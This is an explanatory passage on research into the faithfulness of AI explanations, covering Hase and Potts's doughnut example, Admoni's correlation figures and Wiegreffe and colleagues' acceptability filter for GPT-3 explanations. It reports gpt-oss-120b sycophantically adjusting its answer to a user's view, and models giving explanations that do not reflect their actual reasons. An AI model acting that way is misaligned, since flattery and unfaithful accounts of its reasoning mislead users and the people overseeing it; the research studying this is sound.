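Faithfulness training can make a model report its reasons more accurately without improving the reasons themselves. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed that it was acceptable, and its reasoning mentioned her opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally call it unacceptable, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model was just as sycophantic as before, but anyone who read its reasoning would know to discount the answer.

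Admoni and colleagues found almost no relation between how consistent a model's explanations were with its answers and whether those answers were correct. On everyday questions, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations matched its right and wrong answers about equally well, with average rank correlations of 0.186 for right answers and 0.182 for wrong ones. Training for accuracy directly reduces the number of wrong answers a model has to justify. But the models that Doi and colleagues trained on correct labels became much more accurate without becoming more faithful, so neither kind of training can replace the other.

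Another approach is to filter explanations for acceptability. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write five explanations of the correct answer to each question. They trained a filter on crowd workers' yes-or-no judgements to pick the most acceptable one. On everyday questions, all three judges accepted the filter's choice 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability.

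Acceptability correlated only weakly with factual accuracy (0.17). When the filter replaced GPT-3's default explanation of an everyday question, the replacement was more informative on average but less factual. GPT-3 also explained answers it would not have chosen about as well as it explained its own, so acceptability is not evidence of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that such explanations could lead people to trust a system more than they should, and they advise against using them in real applications until researchers understand this risk better.
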